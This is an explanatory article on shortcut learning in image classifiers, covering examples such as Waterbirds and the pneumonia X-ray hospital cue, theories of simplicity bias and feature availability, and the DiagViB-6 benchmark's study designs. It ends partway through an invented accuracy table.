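# Shortcut learning in vision models and the benchmarks that diagnose it

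## What is a shortcut, and why does an ordinary test miss it?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gets the right answer from the wrong property of its input. The textbook case in computer vision is an animal classifier that relies on the pasture behind a cow instead of the cow. Its predictions are correct as long as new photographs resemble its training photographs, but they go wrong when a cow stands on a beach. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect among the other names that separate research communities have used for the problem. Diagnostic benchmarks are collections of images that deliberately break the usual link between pasture and cow, so that a model's errors reveal which of the two it relies on.

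### Training and testing on the same kind of image

Image classification is the task of giving a picture one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn pixel values into a score for each label. Training starts from images that already carry labels. A loss function ℓ measures how far the network's output lies from the correct label, and an optimiser changes the parameters θ in small steps to bring down the average loss over all n training images:

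θ(ERM) = the θ that minimises (1/n) · Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its label. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The formula has no term for why an image has its label, so a network can learn to rely on any feature that lowers the average error. A feature is any property of an image that the network can use to predict the label.

To check the result, developers shuffle the labelled images before training and set some aside for testing. This is called an in-distribution test because the test images come from the same source, in the same mix, as the training images. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that shuffling loses information. The original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the popular MNIST version mixed the writers evenly across the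 training and test sets. This made the two sets more similar but removed the information about which patterns stay stable from one writer to the next.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule, such as one that memorises individual pictures, fits the training images but fails on held-out images from the same source. A shortcut works on both sets but fails on out-of-distribution images, which differ systematically from the training images. The intended solution works on all three. Held-out images can therefore detect overfitting but not shortcuts, and adding more from the same source only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on that source.

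In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance once location no longer matched the label, so it had learned location. Nothing in the training images marked shape as the intended rule; people looking at them supplied that expectation. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken this particular shortcut. Whether a pattern in the data becomes a shortcut therefore also depends on the network.

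A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general, and a shortcut is a decision rule that relies on one. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two origins of these correlations. Some exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time on water. Others come from data collection, as when only the waterbird photographs have a photographer's signature. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. For a model meant to classify habitats, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one.

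Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found very few machine-learning papers that apply this definition. Machine-learning researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, differs from what a human would use, or does harm. A correlation that is not causal can still hold on new data. For example, the height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so neither causes the other, yet a model could predict one from the other quite well for centuries. Benchmarks mostly test for failure on new data because it can be measured.

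### Cows, camels and a rule that reads the background

Arjovsky and colleagues present the cow and the camel as a thought experiment, which can be worked through with invented numbers. A dataset has 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels. In it, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand, and the held-out test has the same proportions. A rule could ignore the animal and answer "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand.

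| Group | Images in the ordinary test | Images in a balanced test | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 250 | 100% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 250 | 0% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 250 | 100% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 250 | 0% |
| All images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 95% ordinary, 50% balanced |

Each of the four rows of animals is a group, meaning the images that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 0%. In the balanced test, all four groups are the same size, so the background no longer carries information about the label and the rule's accuracy drops to 50%. This is the chance level, the accuracy of guessing at random between two equally common labels.

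Suppose a competing model looks only at the animal and gets 90% right in every group. It scores 90% on both tests, and its worst-group accuracy is also 90%. It is the better classifier, but a developer who goes by the ordinary test will choose the background rule, which scores five points higher on that test. Using the ordinary test to choose between models can therefore favor a shortcut as well as fail to detect it.

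Trained networks seldom rely on the background alone. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built a real dataset of this kind, Waterbirds, by placing photographs of birds on land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network trained by ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. A rule based only on the background would have scored 0% on that group, so the network must also have used some features of the bird.

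Reporting accuracy by group on the ordinary test requires a record of each image's background and enough images in the rare groups. In the cow example, a single photograph of a cow on sand changes that group's accuracy by four percentage points. Delzer and Bender deliberately used small, heavily skewed datasets and found that the shortage of minority-group images in the held-out data made the choice of models and settings unreliable.

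The well-known evidence about real cows that later papers cite is thin. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) printed three photographs of cows, and none of camels, with labels from a commercial tagging service. The service recognised a cow in an Alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled cows by the sea. The paper's measurements concern wild animals photographed by fixed, motion-triggered cameras in the American Southwest. A network misclassified 19.06% of the animal images from cameras it had trained on and 41.04% of those from new cameras. When the images were cropped to the animal, the error still rose from 8.14% to 19.56%. These results are solid evidence that the network did worse in new places, but weaker evidence that backgrounds were the cause, because the gap persisted after cropping removed much of the scenery, and a new camera also brings different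 lighting and viewing angles.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

Medical imaging offers a better-controlled case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from an Indiana University network. Pneumonia labels applied to 34.2% of images at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The team trained networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, with no patient's images in both the training and test sets. They reserved the Indiana images as an external test for the pneumonia models.

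Zech and colleagues scored the models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen pneumonia image above a randomly chosen image without pneumonia, so guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. In the pooled data from Mount Sinai and NIH, about 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using any information about the lungs, therefore puts most such pairs in the right order. They calculated its AUC at 0.861.

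The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on held-out images from the two together. It reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, because identifying the hospital doesn't help when all the images come from the same one. It reached 0.815 on images from Indiana. The network had not trained on any of these test images, and Zech and colleagues stress that the drop differs from overfitting.

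A separate network, trained only to identify the source hospital, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image, which has become the study's best-known detail. But in a sample of NIH images, about 36 of 49 image regions on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so blacking out the token would not have stopped a network from telling the hospitals apart.

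The study is convincing because the team ran an experiment in which they set the strength of the link between hospital and pneumonia. They drew five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%, changing only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
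|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the diagnosis is equally common at each hospital, the internal and external scores agree. The more strongly the hospital predicts the diagnosis, the higher the network scores on the internal test, but none of that gain carries over to Indiana.

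It is less certain how much the shortcut damaged the diagnosis itself. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia images, and the confidence intervals for its best and worst scores in the table overlap. The network trained on both hospitals did no worse on Indiana's images (0.815) than the networks trained on one (0.725 and 0.756). Geirhos and colleagues write that such a model predicts well "without learning much about pneumonia at all", but the figures don't support a claim that strong, because AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 within single hospitals are well above guessing. Some of that performance may again come from cues about where the X-rays were taken, since Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used different scanners and had different pneumonia rates, and a network could tell their portable X-rays apart without error.

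### Breaking the link

Like the diagnostic benchmarks, the engineered cohorts remove a suspected cue or make it uninformative, and leave the task otherwise unchanged. This procedure is older than neural networks. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions, was reading the faces of the people who asked them, and he failed when he could not see a face. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that appeared to distinguish colours in a maze until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

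Keeping everything else the same is harder. A new camera location or a new hospital changes many things at once, so a lower score there shows that the model does not transfer, but not why. Zech and colleagues shifted only the pneumonia rates, so they could attribute the change in the scores to the hospital. Artificial images allow more control. DiagViB-6, for example, lets users vary properties such as hue and shape independently.

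The remaining step is to work out in advance which errors each candidate rule would produce, because average accuracy can mislead even on a balanced test. On the balanced set of cows and camels, the background rule scores 50%, and so does a model that guesses because the new pictures have confused it. The guessing model is right about half the time in every group, while the background rule gets every cow on grass and every camel on sand right and every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong.

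## Why does a network take the shortcut when a better rule is available?

In the cow and camel example, the background rule gets 5% of the training photographs wrong, while a rule that recognised every animal would get none wrong. Trained networks often rely heavily on the background even though ERM minimises the average error, which is lower for the animal rule. ERM defines the goal of training, but the optimiser moves towards that goal in small steps from random starting values, and the network learns some features much sooner than others.

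### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how well the feature alone predicts the label in the training data. In the cow example, the background has a predictivity of 0.95. Availability is how easily a given network extracts the feature from the image. Counting labelled images is enough to calculate predictivity, but availability also depends on the network.

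To vary the two separately, they generated artificial data with two features, each a single number z. For a label y of +1 or −1, they drew z from a bell curve with its centre at yμ and a standard deviation of 1. The predictivity ρ is then the chance that z has the same sign as the label:

ρ = P(sign(z) = y) = Φ(μ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so μ = 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9 and μ = 1.04 gives 0.85. The core feature's predictivity was fixed at 0.9, and the shortcut feature's was never set higher.

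They controlled availability when they turned the two numbers into an input of 100 values. They multiplied each feature by its own random direction and by an amplification factor, then added the results. Amplification makes a feature larger in the input without changing how often it agrees with the label. In other runs, they passed a feature through layers of random nonlinear functions, which the network had to undo to use the feature.

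Hermann and colleagues wrote the formula for the data, so they could compute the classifier that makes the fewest errors. This optimal classifier is a weighted sum of the two features. It gives the shortcut some weight because the shortcut carries information. With predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 and the study's usual within-class correlation of 0.6 between the features, it gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut. Amplification does not change its decisions.

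They then ran each trained network on a 30 × 30 grid of feature values and measured how much more closely its answers followed the shortcut than the core feature. Subtracting the same difference for the optimal classifier gives the shortcut bias, which lies between −1 and +1. A bias of zero means the network uses the shortcut exactly as much as the statistics warrant.

Their standard network had eight layers of 128 units with the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, it relied mainly on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive. In the example they plot, the bias is 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased on the same data, and networks with a nonlinear function between the layers were more biased than otherwise identical linear ones, which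 stayed close to the optimum.

The experiment on depth amplified the shortcut 64 times, but a much smaller advantage was enough with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network over-relied on the circle even when its colour was less predictive than the square's. A background usually covers more of a photograph than the animal does, which may partly explain why networks rely on backgrounds.

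They also offer a theoretical account for networks with one hidden layer. It uses a standard approximation in which training a very wide network amounts to comparing inputs with a fixed similarity function, called a kernel. In a linear network, availability has no effect on how much the predictions depend on each feature. In a ReLU network, the difference between the two dependences has the same sign as

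a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where a is a feature's amplification and μ sets its predictivity as before. The network therefore leans towards the feature with the larger product aμ. At predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the weaker feature comes out ahead once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the other. The difference only shows up in the ninth derivative of the quantity they study, so the result is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size. The paper calls shortcut bias "an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures", but its proof covers a single hidden layer and replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler quadratic.

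### Contests between equally good features

Another way to isolate availability is to make several features perfectly predictive, so that none fits the training data better than another. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) uses such training sets, and DiagViB-6 also includes this design. Suppose that every image in class 1 shows a small object, every image in class 2 a triangle and every image in class 3 a blue object, with size, shape and colour always changing together. A network trained on these images can classify them by any of the three features. The class it assigns to a small blue triangle, which never occurs in training, shows which feature it uses.

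They scored each network on all combinations of the features, once with colour as the correct answer, once with shape, and so on. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% when colour is the correct answer and 33.3% when any other feature is. The images came from DSprites, a set of simple shapes on a black background to which they added colours, and from UTKFace, a set of 33,488 photographs of faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, from ten random starting points.

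On DSprites, all three networks scored near 100% on colour. ResNet-20 also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On UTKFace, the networks used ethnicity most, then gender, then age. None of these came close to explaining their perfect accuracy on images like the training set, so the networks must also have used something unlabelled in the photographs. When Scimeca and colleagues excluded the most used feature as a possible cue, the next most used feature replaced it.

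The order of preference was partly visible before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 images of coloured, textured shapes and trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on sets where either of two features was enough to determine the label. They then trained a simple linear classifier to read each feature from the network's internal activations. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture, and the order was the same in untrained networks with random parameters. Texture came last in this study, but networks trained on ordinary photographs often rely on it, so an order found on one kind of image may not hold on another.

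A network can ignore a feature that it is able to learn, as *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019) showed on one task. Each image was a 30 × 30 grid of black or white pixels, and two cues each identified which of three classes it belonged to: the way that 27 scattered pixels clustered, and a combination of three small symbols, each a "+" or an "x". A fully connected network trained on the symbols alone reached 100% accuracy. When the training images contained both cues, the network scored 96% on images with only the pixel pattern and 33%, which is chance, on images with only the symbols. When trained on one cue at a time, the network needed about 849 passes through the training data to learn the symbols and about 95 to learn the pixel pattern.

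Wolnitza and Dellen then gave 23% of the images a pattern from the wrong class and trained a new network. It scored 85% on symbols alone and 77% on patterns alone. The same kind of network had learned nothing usable about the symbols while the pattern was reliable, but it learned them fairly well once relying on the pattern caused errors.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar experiment with more realistic images. Each image stacked a handwritten MNIST digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a vehicle, and either half was enough to give the label. The networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle. Their accuracy fell to about chance when the digits no longer matched the labels, but hardly changed when the photographs no longer did.

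In all of these experiments except Wolnitza and Dellen's second, the easy feature was as predictive as the hard one. Hermann and Lampinen also tested a less predictive easy feature, using strings of 32 binary digits instead of images. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16 digits, but the hard feature depended on a nonlinear combination of the other 16. The network relied more on the easy feature when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time, although the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. The small training set may be part of the reason, since a complicated pattern is hard to learn from just 256 examples.

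A feature that the network does not use may still be present in its activations. In the image experiments, Hermann and Lampinen could often still read the unused feature to some degree, although training sometimes made it harder to read than in an untrained network. But in the binary-string experiments, they could reliably recover the hard feature only when the network was using it, and more powerful nonlinear classifiers did little better. Repair methods that retrain only a network's last layer depend on the unused feature still being present.

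### Simplicity as an explanation

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to compute simple functions. Scimeca and colleagues use it to explain the order in which their networks prefer cues. They treat each possible setting of a network's parameters as a point in a landscape whose height is the training loss. Many points have almost no loss on the contest data, and the networks at these points may use colour, shape or orientation. If the colour points take up far more of the space, an optimiser that starts at a random point will probably reach one of them.

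To test this, they trained ResNet-20 to use a particular feature, shifted its parameters by varying amounts and trained it again. Networks that started near a colour solution went back to using colour even after large shifts. Networks that started near a shape, scale or orientation solution drifted towards colour as the shifts grew. They also traced a path with nearly zero training loss from a colour solution to an orientation solution. Networks along this path used colour until close to the orientation end.

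To explain why colour takes up so much of the space, they turn to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Earlier theory gives an upper limit on the probability that a network with random parameters computes a function f:

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants with a > 0. The limit halves each time complexity rises by a fixed amount. No algorithm can compute K exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues estimated it by looking for the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could memorise each feature's labels with under 1% error.

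| Feature in DSprites | Parameters needed | Order of use by ResNet-20 | Order of resistance to shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The agreement is good, although scale and shape swap places in the last column and four features are very few for a correlation. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the number of parameters ResNet-20 needs for a feature measures how easily it handles that feature, which is close to the definition of availability. The formula describes randomly picked parameters, so it applies to trained networks only to the extent that training resembles a random pick among the settings that fit the data.

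### How the shortcut gets ahead during training

Two theoretical papers from 2026 follow the training process itself. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition under which a network learns the spurious feature first. They split the training data into a majority, where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and a minority, where it disagrees. The majority's share of the whole dataset is α. With βs for the strength of the spurious feature and βc for the strength of the true one, the condition is

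βs(2α − 1) > βc

The factor 2α − 1 is the majority share minus the minority share, since every minority example counts against the shortcut. Suppose the spurious feature has strength 1 and the true feature has strength 0.8. If the majority makes up 95% of the data, the left side is 0.9 and the network takes the shortcut. At 85%, the left side is 0.7 and it does not. The threshold is 90%. In this model, the network takes the shortcut only if the spurious feature is also stronger than the true one, because 2α − 1 is never more than 1.

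When the condition holds, the expected loss during an initial period of training is below log 2 on majority examples and above log 2 on minority examples. A model that assigns both labels equal probability has a loss of exactly log 2, so the network initially does worse on minority examples than a model that has learned nothing. The proof uses the same kind of kernel approximation as Hermann and colleagues, and it covers only this initial period. Fazla and Hashemi deliberately do not define "strength" precisely, so nobody can check the inequality on a real dataset.

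*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) follows training for much longer and without the kernel approximation, but only for one specific task. Each input is a list of d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither entry alone carries information about the label. The third entry, the spurious feature, equals the label except in a minority of examples, whose share is λ. The other entries are random noise.

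The theorem concerns a two-layer ReLU network in which both layers learn at the same time. The network is trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a batch of examples, and every batch is new. The theorem describes what happens as d grows. It assumes small starting weights, a small learning rate, a network whose width grows with d within set limits, and batches much larger than d. It also assumes that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d, so the minority share tends to zero. Under these assumptions, with a probability that approaches 1, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and to 0% on the minority. This happens within a training run that would be long enough to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent.

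In the proof, the weights on the third entry get a strong push in a consistent direction at the start of training, because that entry correlates directly with the label. The push towards the XOR rule is smaller by a factor of about √d. Both sets of weights then grow exponentially, but the spurious ones have a large head start. Soon the network classifies the majority examples correctly and with confidence, so they contribute very little to further updates. The weights for the XOR rule then almost stop growing, because nearly all the examples from which the network could have learned the rule already have a low loss.

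The vanishing minority is an important assumption. If λ stays fixed, the minority's errors eventually push back against the spurious weights. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough minority, some units picked up the XOR rule after about 500 steps, and the network went on to classify both groups correctly. It did not lose the spurious feature, which survived in a separate set of units. For an idealised single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the XOR weights grow at the rate

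R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.28 for a 5% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority, so the true rule takes roughly three times as long to catch up when the minority is 1%. They call these results preliminary and do not give a full proof for fixed λ.

The two models differ on whether a network always favors the shortcut at first. In the XOR model it does, even when the spurious correlation is fairly weak, because a linear function can use the shortcut but not the true rule. Fazla and Hashemi treat the features as differing only in strength, so a large enough minority can make the network favor the true feature from the beginning.

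### Does more training data help?

If a network needs time and minority examples to learn the true rule, more data should help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a quantitative prediction by treating learning as a form of data compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of N images that they already have. You could send a rule and then the corrections that it needs. The total cost in bits is

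cost = L(rule) + N · (average bits per label, given the rule)

A simple rule has a short description length L but may need many corrections, while a complex rule has a larger L but needs slightly less correction on each image. Under this account, a network should learn whichever rule has the smaller total of L and the length of its corrections.

With invented numbers for the cow example, the background rule might take 200 bits to describe and a perfect animal rule 2,000. If the background rule is right 95% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.29 bits per label, while the animal rule needs no corrections. The animal rule then gives the shorter total description beyond about 6,300 images. If the background rule is right 99% of the time, that threshold rises to about 22,300 images. If it is always right, as in the contests, the background rule gives the shorter description however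 many images of the same kind are added.

Marty and colleagues also predict that adding data can do harm beyond a second threshold. With enough examples, it becomes worthwhile for a network to learn complicated cues that are specific to the sources of its data. These cues improve its predictions on the training distribution but fail elsewhere. The network would therefore favor the true rule only within a range of dataset sizes, and a developer who keeps adding data from the same sources may exceed that range.

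Experiments on altered MNIST digits tested both predictions. Networks had to tell whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple spurious cue. A column of pixels at the edge of the image held a watermark from a bank of arbitrary patterns, which a network had to memorise before it could use them. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to digit shape in one setting, and from digit shape to watermark in the other. Across settings that varied the reliability and complexity of the cues, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

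The prediction requires training networks as well as having the images. To estimate L for a rule, the team trained networks on data where only one cue was informative and added up the extra loss they incurred while learning it. A "simple" rule is therefore one that these networks learn from few examples. The experiment shows that learning curves for separate cues predict fairly well which cue a network will use when they occur together. However, the networks switched gradually, using both cues for a while, whereas the theory predicts a switch at a single point.

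This doesn't contradict the XOR theorem, in which training also keeps adding new examples. The theorem lets the minority share shrink towards zero as the problem grows, so the examples that would count against the shortcut become rarer. With a fixed minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations show the change from a simple rule to a complex one that the compression account predicts.

### How much of this holds for photographs?

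The XOR theorem, Fazla and Hashemi's condition and the kernel analysis by Hermann and colleagues are results about mathematical models. The contests and the compression experiment used trained networks, several of them standard architectures, but mostly artificial images. The most detailed evidence for photographs comes from Waterbirds, whose images are composites of birds and backgrounds.

Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 and, every few passes through the data, recorded its outputs for landbirds on land, using the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background settled much faster than the output for the bird, as their theorem would suggest. However, this result covers only one group in one dataset, and a bird without any background is an unusual input for a network trained only on complete scenes.

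Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on sets of 1,200 Waterbirds images, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they conflicted. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. They found the same pattern in photographs of celebrities, where the network had to predict the label "attractive" and smiling was the second feature.

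From this they conclude that the background is more available than the bird, but only by elimination, because predictivity can't account for the result. Their stronger evidence comes from experiments in which they enlarged the bird, or altered the background by removing patches, taking out its colour, blurring it or adding noise, with at least 500 training runs for each kind of change. Networks trained on these images relied more on the bird. Some of the changes probably lowered the background's predictivity too, because a scene with most of its patches missing gives less information about whether it shows land or water. Removing colour is less open to this objection, since a grey lake is usually still recognisable.

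The small training sets may also have favoured the shortcut, if the compression account is right. Pretraining, or training a network on a large general collection of images before the task at hand, could have the opposite effect. Marty and colleagues suggest that it makes complex rules easier to express, because the network has already learned part of what they require, but they did not test this. Hermann and colleagues repeated their background experiments with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and retrained only its last layer. They report that pretraining helped, but the network still relied more on the bird when the background was harder to use.

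## How does DiagViB-6 separate shortcut use from generalisation?

The tests with equally predictive features show which feature a network relies on, but a network that uses only the easiest one makes no errors on its training data. To find out whether a network can stop relying on a shortcut, researchers need training images in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and they need to control how many there are. *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) describes a suite of artificial datasets for this purpose, developed at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence. The networks predict one basic property, such as shape, rather than the class of an object. In the training images, that property is correlated with another, such as colour.

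Each of these properties is called a factor of variation, or factor, and the designer sets each one independently of the others. A shortcut opportunity is a pattern in the training data that lets a model predict the target factor from another factor. If every car in the training set is red, for example, a model can use colour instead of shape to recognise cars. A generalisation opportunity consists of training examples that weaken such a pattern, making the other factor less predictive. These opportunities may be compositional, as when cars regularly appear in several colours, or frequency-based, as when a rare white elephant appears among grey ones.

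### One image from six factors

Each image is 128 × 128 pixels and shows one handwritten digit on a grey background. The generating program converts an MNIST digit to a binary mask, which fixes the shape. It then picks a hue and two lightness values, giving two colours such as a dark and a medium blue. A crop from a greyscale texture image sets the mix of the two colours in each pixel, so a brick texture appears as darker and lighter blue bricks. Finally, the program resizes the digit and places it on the background.

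| Factor | Number of classes | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 9 | the cells of a three-by-three layout |
| Hue | 6 | red, yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta |
| Lightness | 4 | dark to bright |
| Scale | 5 | about 0.7 to 1.45 times normal size |
| Shape | 10 | the digits 0 to 9 |
| Texture | 5 | tiles, wood, carpet, bricks, lava |

The classes give 54,000 possible combinations. Images within a class also vary, so a network can't succeed by memorising a single shade or outline. The class "2" contains many people's handwriting, and "red" covers 30 degrees of the colour wheel, with a 30-degree gap before yellow.

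The designer can set the factors independently, but they still interact in the image. A 1 covers fewer pixels than an 8 at the same scale, and texture is only visible inside the strokes. The published code of Eulig and colleagues slightly enlarges the MNIST digits for this reason. The choice of classes also affects how available a factor is to a network. Six shades of blue, for example, would be harder to tell apart than six hues spread around the colour wheel. Eulig and colleagues call their choice of classes arbitrary and do not claim that the suite measures how strong a shortcut each factor is in general.

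Each experiment uses three classes of every factor, which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations. One factor is the target, which the network must predict, and another is the companion, which goes with the target in the training images. The other four factors vary freely. Six targets with five possible companions each make 30 ordered pairs, and DiagViB-6 repeats each experiment with five random draws of classes, so covering all the pairs takes 150 training runs for each type of network. Every run starts from the same initial parameters, so the spread across draws reflects the choice of classes and not the starting point.

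Each run uses 43,740 training images, 8,748 validation images and 10,000 test images. If all 729 combinations occur equally often, each has 60 training images. In the most restricted study, only 243 combinations occur, each with 180 training images. The total is the same, so a low score in that study can't be due to a smaller training set.

### Seven patterns on a three-by-three grid

Suppose the target is shape (the digits 2, 3 and 4) and the companion is hue (blue, red and green). This gives nine combinations, and the studies differ in which ones appear in training and how often. The paper's own example is the mixed study, CHGO, in which the 2 is always blue while the 3 and the 4 are red or green. The table applies the same digits and colours to every study. The added colours in the CGO rows are one possible random draw.

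| Study | Training colours of 2 | Training colours of 3 | Training colours of 4 | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSO | all three | all three | all three | all nine combinations |
| ZGO | blue | red | green | unseen combinations |
| CGO-1 | blue, red | red | green | unseen combinations |
| CGO-2 | blue, red | red, green | green | unseen combinations |
| CGO-3 | blue, red | red, green | green, blue | unseen combinations |
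| CHGO | blue | red, green | red, green | 2 in an unseen colour |
| FGO-5, 10, 20 | mostly blue | mostly red | mostly green | the rare combinations |

In the zero shortcut opportunities (ZSO) study, every digit appears in every colour equally often, so hue does not help predict shape. The test images follow the same distribution as the training images. The study measures how well a network can learn the target when no other factor predicts it.

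Zero generalisation opportunities (ZGO) is the opposite extreme. In training, each digit has a single colour that no other digit shares. The test then pairs digits with colours that belonged to other digits in training.

The three CGO (compositional generalisation opportunities) studies start from the three digit-colour combinations of ZGO and add one, two or three more at random, always keeping at least one unseen colour per digit for the test. With three additions, every digit has two colours in training and one unseen colour.

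CHGO, the compositional hybrid, has five training combinations, like CGO-2, but puts the shortcut and the generalisation opportunities in different classes. Eulig and colleagues compare it to a world in which school buses are always yellow and other cars can be any colour except yellow. They argue that a good vision model should learn from the other cars that colour does not determine shape, and then recognise a red bus. The reported score therefore covers only the class whose colour never varied, in this example the digit 2.

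The FGO (frequency-based generalisation opportunities) studies keep the main pattern of ZGO but break it in 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images. In FGO-5, about 2,187 images break the pattern, or roughly 365 for each of the six rare combinations if they are equally common. Every combination in an FGO test also occurs in training, so the test measures whether a minority of examples is enough to prevent shortcut use, not whether a network can handle a new combination.

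### Reading a score when the link is broken

In the ZGO test, a network that uses shape classifies a red 2 as a 2, while one that uses hue classifies it as a 3, because red went with 3 in training. Every test image has a colour that belonged to a different digit in training, so a network that relies only on hue scores 0%. Guessing among the three digits scores about 33%. A score near zero is therefore more informative than a score at chance, because a network must recognise colour reliably to be wrong every time.

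The upper reference point is the ZSO score rather than 100%. Eulig and colleagues report that ResNet-18 reached at least 99% on five factors in ZSO but only 62% on texture. A texture score of about 62% in another study would therefore match its ZSO result, while the same score on shape would be a large drop.

Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. An average of 33% over five draws may come from a network that guesses, or from one that uses the companion factor in some draws and the target in others. The scores for each draw would distinguish these cases.

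Two summary measures reduce the five companions of a target factor to single numbers. Write accᵢⱼ for the accuracy, averaged over the three classes, when the network predicts factor i and factor j is its companion. The factor-aggregated average (FAAvg) and the factor-aggregated minimum (FAMin) are then

FAAvgᵢ = average over draws of (mean of accᵢⱼ over the five companions j)

FAMinᵢ = average over draws of (lowest accᵢⱼ among the five companions j)

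The following accuracies for predicting shape are invented:

| Companion of shape | Position | Hue | Lightness | Scale | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 20% | 95% | 90% | 70% | 100% |
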